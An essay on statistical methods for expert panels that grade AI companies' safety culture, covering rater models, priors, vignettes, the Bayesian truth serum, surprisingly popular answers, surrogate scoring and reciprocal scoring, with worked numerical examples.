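Response consistency is harder to check, but V-Dem's experience suggests that thresholds shift with the cases a rater has in mind. Experts on the nineteenth century also rated the years from 1900 to 1920, and many of them gave higher ratings than the experts who had started from 1900. Pemstein and colleagues think this is probably because most countries were worse before 1900, so the early twentieth century looks good by comparison. V-Dem had a similar problem with new experts who rated only recent years. It now asks new recruits to rate 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000 as well. Their ratings are closer than earlier recruits' were to those of experts who rated the full period.

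Reviewers of AI companies could easily drift in the same way. Someone who has just read six vignettes about reckless companies may grade the next real one generously, so the organiser should mix vignettes with real companies and vary the order between reviewers. A mixed order would not help if reviewers find it easier to give low grades to invented companies because those companies cannot sue them or offer them a job.

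### Which experts prove reliable

In *What makes experts reliable?* (2019), Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues examined which V-Dem experts had the highest estimated reliability. They compared these reliability estimates with facts about the experts and how they had rated, using six randomly chosen questions, including ones on harassment of journalists and women's freedom of discussion.

Experts whose ratings varied more were more reliable on all six questions, perhaps because they paid more attention to changes in the country. More confident experts also tended to be more reliable on five of the six questions. Gender and age made little difference and, more surprisingly, neither did living in the country being rated.

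As a crude test of knowledge, the researchers also asked experts after the survey how democratic they considered several well-known countries. Those who called Sweden undemocratic or North Korea democratic tended to be less reliable on four of the six survey questions. These are close to calibration questions, since hardly anyone disputes the answers. A panel judging AI companies could use vignettes for the same purpose, and a reviewer who prefers company Q to company P should at least have to explain why.

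Most of these relationships were weak compared with the uncertainty in the estimates, so they would be a poor basis for choosing individual reviewers. The country and year explained much of the variation in reliability, which suggests that reliability depends on the difficulty of the case as well as on the expert. Here, "reliable" means only that an expert's ratings follow the same pattern as those of colleagues who rated the same cases, after allowing for thresholds, so an expert who alone notices something important would look unreliable.

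### Rater models against plain averages

Researchers can test a rater model only on simulated data, where they know the true values. In *IRT Models for Expert-Coded Panel Data*, Marquardt and Pemstein (2018) used simulated ratings that imitated V-Dem's to compare plain averages with item response theory (IRT) models, the statistical family that includes V-Dem's model. The IRT models recovered the true values better when experts differed in reliability and in their use of the scale. When experts did not differ, the models generally still performed well, so using them unnecessarily did little harm.

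In a later study, *Estimating latent traits from expert surveys* (2021), Marquardt and Pemstein simulated ratings under several assumptions about how experts arrive at them. The results were less favourable to rater models in general. Plain averages did about as well as the better rater models when experts made small errors, and worse when they made large ones. The better models were hierarchical, meaning that they assumed raters' thresholds were similar and used data from other raters to help estimate the thresholds of those with few ratings. Models without this assumption did poorly under most conditions, as did the median, which Delphi panels commonly report. The median discards a lot of information when there are only a few possible grades.

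Both researchers helped develop V-Dem's model. More importantly, the simulated experts made errors independently, so these studies cannot show how the models perform when all experts make the same mistake. For an AI panel, the results suggest a rater model is worth using if reviewers differ a lot, but a badly specified one can be worse than the average it replaces.

### Sixty-three grades for 44 parameters

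V-Dem has thousands of experts and ratings covering more than a century, whereas a panel of seven reviewers who grade nine companies on one five-grade item produces 63 grades. V-Dem's model would have to estimate 44 parameters from them (nine latent values, 28 thresholds and seven reliabilities), which is fewer than one and a half grades per parameter. Two of the parameters only fix the zero point and the unit of the scale.

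Six vignettes would bring the total to 105 grades for 50 parameters, since each vignette adds seven grades and only one unknown. The model would then have 15 grades from each reviewer to estimate five personal parameters, which is clearly better than nine but still very few. Even if an analyst knew the companies' latent values and the reviewers' exact perceptions, the typical error in a reviewer's σ would be about 24% with nine cases and about 18% with 15. With only grades to work from, the errors would be larger. The panel could probably identify a very erratic reviewer, but could not rank the others by reliability.

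With so few grades, the results depend heavily on priors. A prior is a probability distribution that the analyst gives a parameter before seeing the ratings, and it pulls the estimate towards plausible values. The fewer ratings there are, the stronger the pull. V-Dem uses priors for all three kinds of parameters:

- Reliability is close to average, and no expert reads the scale upside down.
- An expert's thresholds are close to those of other experts on the same country, which are in turn close to the world average. Pemstein and colleagues admit that the figure they chose for how close is somewhat arbitrary.
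- A country's latent value is close to the average of its experts' ratings, with more weight for experts who said they were confident.

On an AI panel, if a reviewer never gave more than a 3, their grades wouldn't show where their threshold for a 5 is, so the prior for thresholds would keep the estimate close to everyone else's. The prior for reliability would keep the reviewers' weights nearly equal unless someone's grades were very unusual. The result would be fairly close to a plain average corrected for severity.

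The prior for latent values would matter most for the companies at the bottom, such as the four with an F for governance in the Index. If every reviewer gives a company the lowest grade, lowering its latent value always makes those grades more probable, so only the prior stops the estimate from falling indefinitely. The distance between such a company and the others therefore depends largely on the analyst's choice of prior. V-Dem had the opposite problem with northern European countries that received perfect ratings year after year. A standard prior, centred on the middle of the scale, pulled some of them down towards the average country, so V-Dem centres the prior on each country's own ratings.

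Analysts should choose the priors for this correction before seeing the grades, and also publish the results under at least one reasonable alternative set of priors. If DeepSeek and Mistral swap ranks when the priors change, the panel's grades don't show which company has the better safety culture.

The Rasch model is simpler and needs fewer assumptions. With six vignettes, it has 26 parameters for the same 105 grades: 15 latent values, seven severities and four steps. It has no separate reliability for each reviewer with which to detect an erratic one, but the panel has little chance of measuring those reliabilities anyway. Alternatively, the reviewers could grade leadership, speaking up, learning and the power to stop work separately. If each reviewer's thresholds and reliability are the same for all four, V-Dem's model has 252 grades for 71 parameters, even without vignettes. But the model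 would be wrong about a reviewer who is stricter about speaking up than about leadership, as some may be.

Regrading the same companies every six months adds less information than it seems to, because a reviewer who copies last edition's F into this edition has made only one judgment. V-Dem handles a similar problem by treating any period in which no expert changes a rating as a single observation, since experts often judge long periods as a whole. If it counted every year separately, experts who gave Sweden the same rating for 50 years would seem to have agreed 50 times and would look extremely reliable.

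### Checks on one rater at a time

The models measure reliability by comparing raters with each other. An organiser can also check raters against themselves, by asking them to grade some cases twice. If d is the difference between the two grades for a case and n is the number of repeated cases, then

σ² = Σd² / (2n)

Suppose a reviewer grades six cases twice and the differences are 0, 1, 0, −1, 0 and 1. The sum of the squares is 3, so σ² is 3/12 = 0.25, and the reviewer's random error is half a grade. This calculation uses only the reviewer's own grades, so it is a useful check when the model estimates that a reviewer is unreliable. If that reviewer gives nearly the same grades both times, they disagree with the others for a reason, such as different information or a different idea of what safety culture is, and not because they grade erratically.

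Vignettes are better than real companies for testing whether reviewers rate consistently, because reviewers would remember what they gave OpenAI two weeks ago. The organiser can repeat a vignette with the company's name and minor details changed, and place the two versions far apart. Six repeated vignettes would take each reviewer perhaps half an hour. Consistent ratings only rule out carelessness, since a reviewer can make the same mistake twice.

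V-Dem also checks each expert's latest ratings by predicting them from the expert's earlier thresholds and reliability and from other experts' ratings of the same cases, then looking for large deviations. On an AI panel, this could reveal a reviewer who suddenly starts rating one company much more favorably, for example after taking a job there.

The organiser can also disguise real companies. Reviewers grade a company from the ordinary evidence file and, at another time, from a version without names, products or other obvious clues. If they grade the named version higher, the company's name has probably influenced them. If each grade has a random error of half a grade, the average difference for one company across seven reviewers has a standard error of 0.27, so a difference of half a grade would be only suggestive. If the organiser disguises four companies, the standard error of the overall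 difference falls to 0.13.

It is difficult to disguise a company well. Anyone who follows the field will recognise the company that dismissed an executive who had opposed an erotica feature, or the one whose former director wrote a memoir. The organiser should ask reviewers to guess the company and analyse the correct guesses separately. The organiser may also need to reduce famous cases to bare facts, such as "the company waited 29 days before it informed the victim", but this removes context that reviewers might need.

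Reviewers may also have a good reason to grade the two versions differently. The company's name can remind them of true facts that the file omits, just as the names of AI agents helped Lorenz and Fritz's language models estimate benchmark results. But if reviewers cannot say which facts raised their grade for the named company, its reputation is the more likely explanation.

### Errors that all raters share

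V-Dem's model allows for random errors and for differences in thresholds. Pemstein and colleagues write that it "largely assumes away" other systematic biases. Suppose that a company publishes polished safety reports and that all reviewers think better of its culture as a result. The perceived value is then

perceived value = z + b + e

where b is the error that all reviewers make about this company. Their grades depend only on the sum z + b, so the model cannot separate the two and reports the sum as the company's latent value.

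Suppose z is −0.5 and b is 1, so the reviewers perceive values around 0.5. If each reviewer had a random error of 0.5 and the analyst could see the perceived values exactly, seven reviewers would give a 95% interval of about 0.13 to 0.87. Seventy reviewers would narrow it to about 0.38 to 0.62. Neither interval contains the true value of −0.5, and the larger panel would give the analyst more confidence in the wrong value.

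Vignettes do not reveal mistaken beliefs that raters share about a real company, because they provide all the relevant facts and test only how raters turn those facts into grades. Reviewers can agree perfectly about the vignette companies P and Q and still all be wrong about what happens inside a real one. Disguising the real companies can expose errors caused by a famous name, but not errors caused by the evidence file itself.

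Comparisons with other measures have the same weakness. V-Dem's index of electoral democracy correlates at 0.85 and 0.90 with two older measures of democracy, but Coppedge and colleagues consider such comparisons of limited use. The people who produce different measures probably rely on much of the same news and scholarship.

A rater model can make a shared error worse. Suppose that polished reports mislead six of the seven reviewers, and that the error they share varies between companies with a standard deviation of 1. The seventh has spoken to employees and is not misled. Each reviewer also makes random errors with a σ of 0.5. The model will treat the seventh reviewer's disagreements with the others as random errors and estimate that reviewer's σ at about 1.1. Weighting by 1/σ² then gives the seventh reviewer about 3% of the influence, compared with 14% in a plain average.

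## Scoring raters against one another

Rater models use only the grades. Organisers can learn more by also asking reviewers about each other, for example whose judgement they trust or what answers they expect from the rest of the panel. The analyst can check those expectations as soon as everyone has replied.

### Reputation among colleagues

The crudest method is to ask experts which of them are good. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested this in six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, with 123 experts in fields such as medicine, quarantine and ecology. After brief introductions, the experts privately rated, from 0 to 10, how well they and everyone else would do on test questions about the workshop's topic. Each group then answered five to ten factual questions, discussed the answers and answered again.

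The experts largely agreed about which of them were good. In each workshop, experts' ratings of themselves correlated at 0.68 to 0.94 with the average rating from their colleagues. The agreement was strong even where most of them were strangers and had only a one-minute introduction to judge by. Experts with more years of experience also received higher ratings from their colleagues.

These ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. The correlation between how highly experts were rated and how accurate they were ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 for the first answers and from −0.12 to 0.47 for the final ones. None of the correlations was statistically significant, but with at most 25 people in a workshop, a moderate correlation could easily have gone undetected. Pooling the six workshops gives a correlation of about 0.18 for the final answers, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.36. At 0.18,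 reputation would explain about 3% of the variation in accuracy.

Burgman and colleagues also found that the group's average answers were about as accurate as those of its best-regarded member, or more accurate. The comparison favours the average, because they used the group's answers from after the discussion but the best-regarded member's from before it, and discussion improved accuracy in every workshop. Still, an organiser who picks reviewers for their standing in the field has little reason to think that the most eminent one grades best.

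### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Dražen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a scoring method for questions whose answers nobody can check, which he called the Bayesian truth serum. Each rater gives an answer and also predicts what share of the raters will give each possible answer. The score has two parts:

information score = ln(x / g)

prediction score = Σ x × ln(p/x)

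Here x is the share of raters who gave an answer, g is the geometric mean of the shares that raters predicted for it, and p is the share that the rater being scored predicted for it. The information score uses only the answer that rater gave, while the prediction score sums over all possible answers.

Suppose 200 people who follow the AI industry answer the question "Can staff at this company safely object to a launch?" Nearly all of them predict that 20% will say no, and 30% do. Answering "no" then scores ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41, and answering "yes" scores ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13. The prediction score is zero for someone who predicted exactly 30% and negative for anyone else. A prediction of 20% scores −0.03, and a prediction of 5% scores −0.32.

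The score depends on how common an answer is compared with how common people expected it to be, so "no" earns more even though most people said yes. Raters who expect to be in the minority can therefore do well without joining the majority, whereas in a Delphi panel they may feel pressure to conform.

### Why honesty can pay

The method relies on people treating their own impression as evidence of what others think. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives a numerical example that can be adapted to this question. Before forming an impression, every rater believes there is a 70% chance the company looks bad, in which case 80% of raters will think the answer is no, and a 30% chance it looks good, in which case 10% will.

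By Bayes' rule, a rater whose impression is "no" should expect 76% of the others to share it, and one whose impression is "yes" should expect 34% to say no. If 76% do say no, the geometric mean of all the predictions for "no" is 63%, because the raters who said yes predicted a lower share. A rater with the impression "no" can therefore expect "no" to be more common than predicted. If this rater's expectation is correct, an honest "no" scores ln(0.764/0.631), or 0.19, and a false "yes" scores −0.24.

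Honest answers are then an equilibrium, which means that no rater can expect to gain by changing strategy if the others don't change theirs. The proof assumes that all raters start from the same beliefs about how opinion might divide (a common prior), although the analyst doesn't need to know those beliefs. It also assumes that they differ only in the impressions they then form, and that these impressions are independent of one another once the state of the company is fixed. Finally, it assumes that the panel is large, and that raters want the highest expected score and believe the others are answering honestly.

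If all this holds, the total score also ranks the raters. In the example, suppose the company does look bad and 80% say no. Raters whose impression was "no" had given that state a probability of 95%, and those whose impression was "yes" had given it 34%. Their total scores are about 0.20 and −0.82, which differ by the logarithm of the ratio of 95% to 34%. So the score measures how well raters anticipated the panel's opinion, and it measures their knowledge of the company only to the extent that this opinion reflects what goes on there.

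Most experiments with the serum have tested whether it makes people more honest. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) reports several studies, which mainly asked people what they recognised. A later study by Frank and colleagues found that the serum improved honesty in online surveys. It is therefore more suitable for surveying a company's own staff than outside reviewers. Staff know whether they can object but may not want to say so, while reviewers may be candid and still be wrong. However, employees who fear retaliation will probably care more about anonymity than about a small bonus.

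### Three raters or seven

On a panel of seven, the share of raters who say no can change only in steps of 14 percentage points. If the panel predicted that 20% would say no, "no" scores −0.34 when one rater gives that answer and 0.36 when two do. One rater changing their mind can therefore make the answer look surprisingly common instead of surprisingly rare.

With very small panels, the original Bayesian truth serum can reward lying. Witkowski and Parkes calculate that with three raters and the beliefs in their example, a rater whose impression is "no" expects a total score of −0.45 for answering "no" and 0.30 for answering "yes". Much of the problem comes from a correction that adds one imaginary answer of each kind so that no answer has a share of zero. With three raters, each comparison uses two imaginary answers and only one real one.

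Their own version works for any panel of three or more. To score one rater's answer, the analyst

1. takes a second rater's prediction of the share who will say no;
2. moves it up if the first rater said no and down if the first rater said yes, by the distance to the nearer end of the scale, so that 34% becomes 68% or 0%;
3. scores the result, y, as a forecast of a third rater's answer, which earns 2y − y² if the third rater says no and 1 − y² if the third rater says yes.

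The analyst scores the first rater's own prediction by the same rule and adds the two scores. In the example, an honest "no" now has an expected information score of 0.79, compared with 0.66 for a false "yes".

Witkowski and Parkes give a mathematical proof but no experiment with people. Their version still needs a common prior and works only for questions with two answers, so the organiser would have to replace a letter grade with questions such as "Does this company deserve at least a C?"

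### Surprisingly popular answers

Prelec later used the same two reports to choose an answer instead of scoring the people who gave it. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes selecting the answer that is more popular than people predicted. For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say yes and expect others to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect most people to get it wrong. Almost everyone therefore predicts a large majority for "yes". As PsyPost explains, "no" gets more votes than predicted, so the method selects it.

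The researchers tested the rule on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and the prices of artworks. In one of the seven datasets, 20 people judged 90 artworks. According to MIT News, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote, 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by people's confidence, and 22.2% fewer than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence. If a majority vote gets 30 of 100 questions wrong, a 21.3% reduction leaves about 24 wrong.

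Prelec and colleagues prove that their rule finds the best answer under assumptions they consider reasonable. They intend it for one-off problems too, such as panel decisions about scientific merit or historical disputes. Judging a company's culture is a one-off problem of this kind, but they tested the rule only on questions with known answers.

The rule is attractive for a culture panel because it can select an informed minority's answer. Suppose six reviewers have read a company's policies and say that staff can safely object. A seventh, who has spoken to employees, says they cannot. The six predict that 5% of the panel will say no and the seventh predicts 10%, so the average prediction is just under 6%. The actual share is 14%, which is higher than predicted, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer. The rule therefore selects the seventh reviewer's answer, although a rater model might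 give that reviewer almost no influence.

The rule would also choose the seventh reviewer's answer if that reviewer had a grudge against the company and no information. On a panel of seven, a single dissenter wins whenever the members predict, on average, that less than 14% of the panel will give the dissenting answer. The rule assumes that people who know their view is unusual hold it because they have better evidence. That is plausible for questions about state capitals, but in a field full of public disputes, people can know that others disagree with them and still be wrong.

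### Other raters as a noisy answer key

Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, treat another rater's answer as a stand-in for the truth that is sometimes wrong. If the analyst knows how often it is wrong, a correction can remove the effect of the errors on average. Let S(true) and S(false) be the scores that a forecast would earn if the statement were true or false. If the other rater is wrong at a rate e in both cases, and says that the statement is true, the surrogate score is

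((1 − e) × S(true) − e × S(false)) / (1 − 2e)

If the other rater says that the statement is false, S(true) and S(false) change places.

Suppose a reviewer gives a 90% chance that a statement about a company is true, and the scoring rule is 1 minus the squared error. Scored against the truth, the reviewer would get 0.99 if the statement is true and 0.19 if it is false. If the other rater's error rate, e, is 20%, the surrogate score is about 1.26 when that rater says the statement is true and −0.08 when that rater says it is false. If the statement is true, the other rater will say so 80% of the time, so the reviewer's average surrogate score is 0.8 × 1.26 − 0.2 × 0.08, or 0.99, the same as the score against the truth.

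The analyst has to estimate the raters' error rates from how often two or three raters give the same answer to the same question. This requires many questions, raters whose errors are independent, and error rates that stay the same across questions. The analyst also has to know whether true or false statements are more common.

Liu and Chen applied the method to the seven datasets from the tests of surprisingly popular answers, without using the correct answers. In the dataset with 20 people and 90 artworks, the surrogate scores came close to the participants' true scores, while scores from the original truth serum generally failed to rank the participants correctly. The surrogate scores also came close to the true scores in a forecasting competition with more than 1,000 people and over 100 political events.

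The method was less accurate for skin lesions. The true error rates for the two possible diagnoses were 29% and 43%, but the method estimated them at 13% and 29%. When several doctors make the same error on a lesion, it looks like agreement on the right answer, which would explain why the method overestimated their accuracy.

Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, used scores of this kind to find good forecasters. They ranked people by one of five scores, all based only on other people's forecasts, and averaged the forecasts of the top 10% or the top ten people, whichever was more. Across 14 datasets, these averages were consistently more accurate than four existing ways of combining forecasts without known answers, including a plain average and a method based on surprising popularity. The choice of score made no significant difference. Other people's answers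 can therefore help to identify skill, at least in a crowd, but this selection rule would not narrow a panel of seven because it keeps at least ten people.

A culture panel would also have trouble estimating the error rates. A formula in Liu and Chen's proof guarantees, with 95% confidence, that an estimated rate of agreement is within 10 percentage points of the true one only when there are about 240 samples for each of three quantities. A panel rating four parts of culture at nine companies would answer only 36 questions. When raters differ in accuracy, the formula for agreement between two raters allows a further error of up to 2/(N − 2), where N is the number of raters. With seven raters, that is 40 percentage points, however many questions they answer. These are worst-case limits, and the actual errors would probably be smaller, but a small panel is still far from meeting the conditions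 the method needs.

*Replication Markets* (2020) describes a project that used surrogate scores for people's confidence in scientific claims. The researchers caution that, without the true answers, they could not claim much about whether they had found the best experts.

### Predicting another group's answer

In reciprocal scoring, forecasters earn a reward for predicting the median answer of a separate group of skilled forecasters. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) reason that if each group expects the other to work hard at finding the truth, its best strategy is to do the same.

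Their first study tested whether this makes forecasts less accurate. In June 2021, 1,284 people predicted ten quantities for the end of the month, such as Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One group could win $100 prizes for coming closest to the actual outcomes, and another for coming closest to the answers of a panel of 17 superforecasters. A control group could win the same prizes by lottery. Lower scores in the table are better, and zero is the control group's average.

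| Group | People | Median error, best guesses | Median error, all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes by lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for matching the outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring for best guesses and slightly worse when the researchers counted all five percentiles. Both did better than the lottery. But information about oil prices and Covid cases is public, so the participants could assume that superforecasters would find it. Reviewers of a company's culture could not assume that others would find out what happens in its meetings.

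In the second study, in August 2020, two separate teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many American lives each of 13 Covid policies would save, which nobody could observe. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. Later research by others supported some of the ranking, such as the low places for contact tracing and for a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave less support to the forecasters' ranking of the three-week stay-at-home order as the most effective single policy.

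The forecasters also estimated total deaths without any new policy, and the results show that teams can agree and still be wrong. Their median estimate for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000 deaths, but about 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

Karger and colleagues worry that a forecaster will ignore private information that the other group lacks. They suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the same information, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. With four people it is 66%, so a reviewer who has heard something from a former employee would usually score better by leaving it out. If one panel worked from documents and another from interviews, reciprocal scoring would reward each panel for ignoring what only it knows.

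Their model also shows how far a reward can pull an answer away from what someone believes. A forecaster cares about being close to the truth, with weight α, and about being close to the other forecasters, with weight π. The best answer is then

(α × own estimate + π × expected answer of the others) / (α + π)

A forecaster who expects the others to agree can report honestly without losing any reward. But suppose a reviewer thinks that 30% of a company's safety staff feel able to delay a launch and expects the other panel to say 60%. If the reviewer cares three times as much about the reward as about the truth, their best answer is 52.5%. In the Covid study, 7 of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, with an average difference of about 15%.

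### Advocates and industry staff on one panel

The assumption of a common prior is particularly doubtful for a panel judging AI companies. The panel might include campaigners for regulation and people who have worked in the industry, who disagree about the companies and about what everyone else thinks.

Suppose an advocate believes that staff cannot safely object, but expects only 20% of a large panel to say so because the panel is full of industry people. The advocate also thinks that industry people overestimate the number of critics, and so expects the average prediction of that share to be 35%. Under the truth serum, the advocate would expect an honest "no" to score ln(0.20/0.35), or −0.56, and a false "yes" to score ln(0.80/0.65), or 0.21, so lying would look like the better strategy.

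Surprisingly popular answers have a similar problem. Suppose three advocates say no, four industry people say yes, and the advocates predict that 60% will say no. If the industry people predict 10%, the average prediction is 31%. The actual share is 43%, which is higher than predicted, so "no" wins. If the industry people know the advocates better and predict 40%, the average rises to 49% and "yes" wins, although nobody has learned anything more about the company.

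Witkowski and Parkes removed the need for a common prior by asking raters for predictions before and after they receive their information. An organiser could ask reviewers for a first prediction before giving them the evidence file. This would help with reviewers who are new to a company, but most experts have followed these companies for years and already have opinions about them.

There are also equilibria in which raters do not report honestly. In Witkowski and Parkes's version for small panels, if every reviewer says yes and predicts that nobody will say no, each gets two points, the highest possible score. In their example, an honest rater whose impression is "no" expects about 1.6. Reviewers could reach such a result without conspiring, because the grades from the last edition of an index are an obvious thing to copy. Liu and Chen cite an experiment in which people reached untruthful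 equilibria more often than the truthful one. Karger and colleagues argue that one forecaster whom everyone knows to be diligent is enough to rule out lazy equilibria, but they assume that all the forecasters would reach the same answer if they worked hard.

This assumes that reviewers care about their scores. A prize of $100 improved the forecasts of people recruited online, but it is unlikely to matter to an expert who hopes for a job at one of the companies. Weighting reviewers' answers by their scores would appeal to people who want influence, and some of them would try to manipulate the outcome. A reviewer who wants a company to fail can answer "no" and predict that nobody else will. On a panel of seven, lowering one prediction from 35% to zero lowers the average prediction by five percentage points, which makes "no" more likely to be surprisingly popular.

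The methods differ in which failures they can expose, but none can expose an error that all the raters share.

| Method | Can expose | Cannot expose |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reputation | A reviewer whom colleagues do not trust | A respected reviewer who is wrong |
| Bayesian truth serum | A reviewer who misjudges what the others think | A candid reviewer who is wrong about the company |
| Surprisingly popular answers | A majority unaware that some reviewers disagree | Whether the dissenters know more or are merely stubborn |
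| Surrogate scoring | A reviewer who answers carelessly over many questions | Reviewers who make the same mistakes on the same questions |
| Reciprocal scoring | A reviewer whose answers are far from those of another skilled group | Two groups that rely on the same misleading sources |

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends measures of this kind as a supplement to scores based on real outcomes. On a panel of seven, reviewers' predictions of one another's grades would be more useful for deciding whom to question than for setting weights. If a reviewer gives a company an F and correctly predicts that most of the others will give it a C, the organiser should ask what that reviewer knows that the others don't. A reviewer who gives an F and expects everyone else to do the same may not know the arguments for a C.
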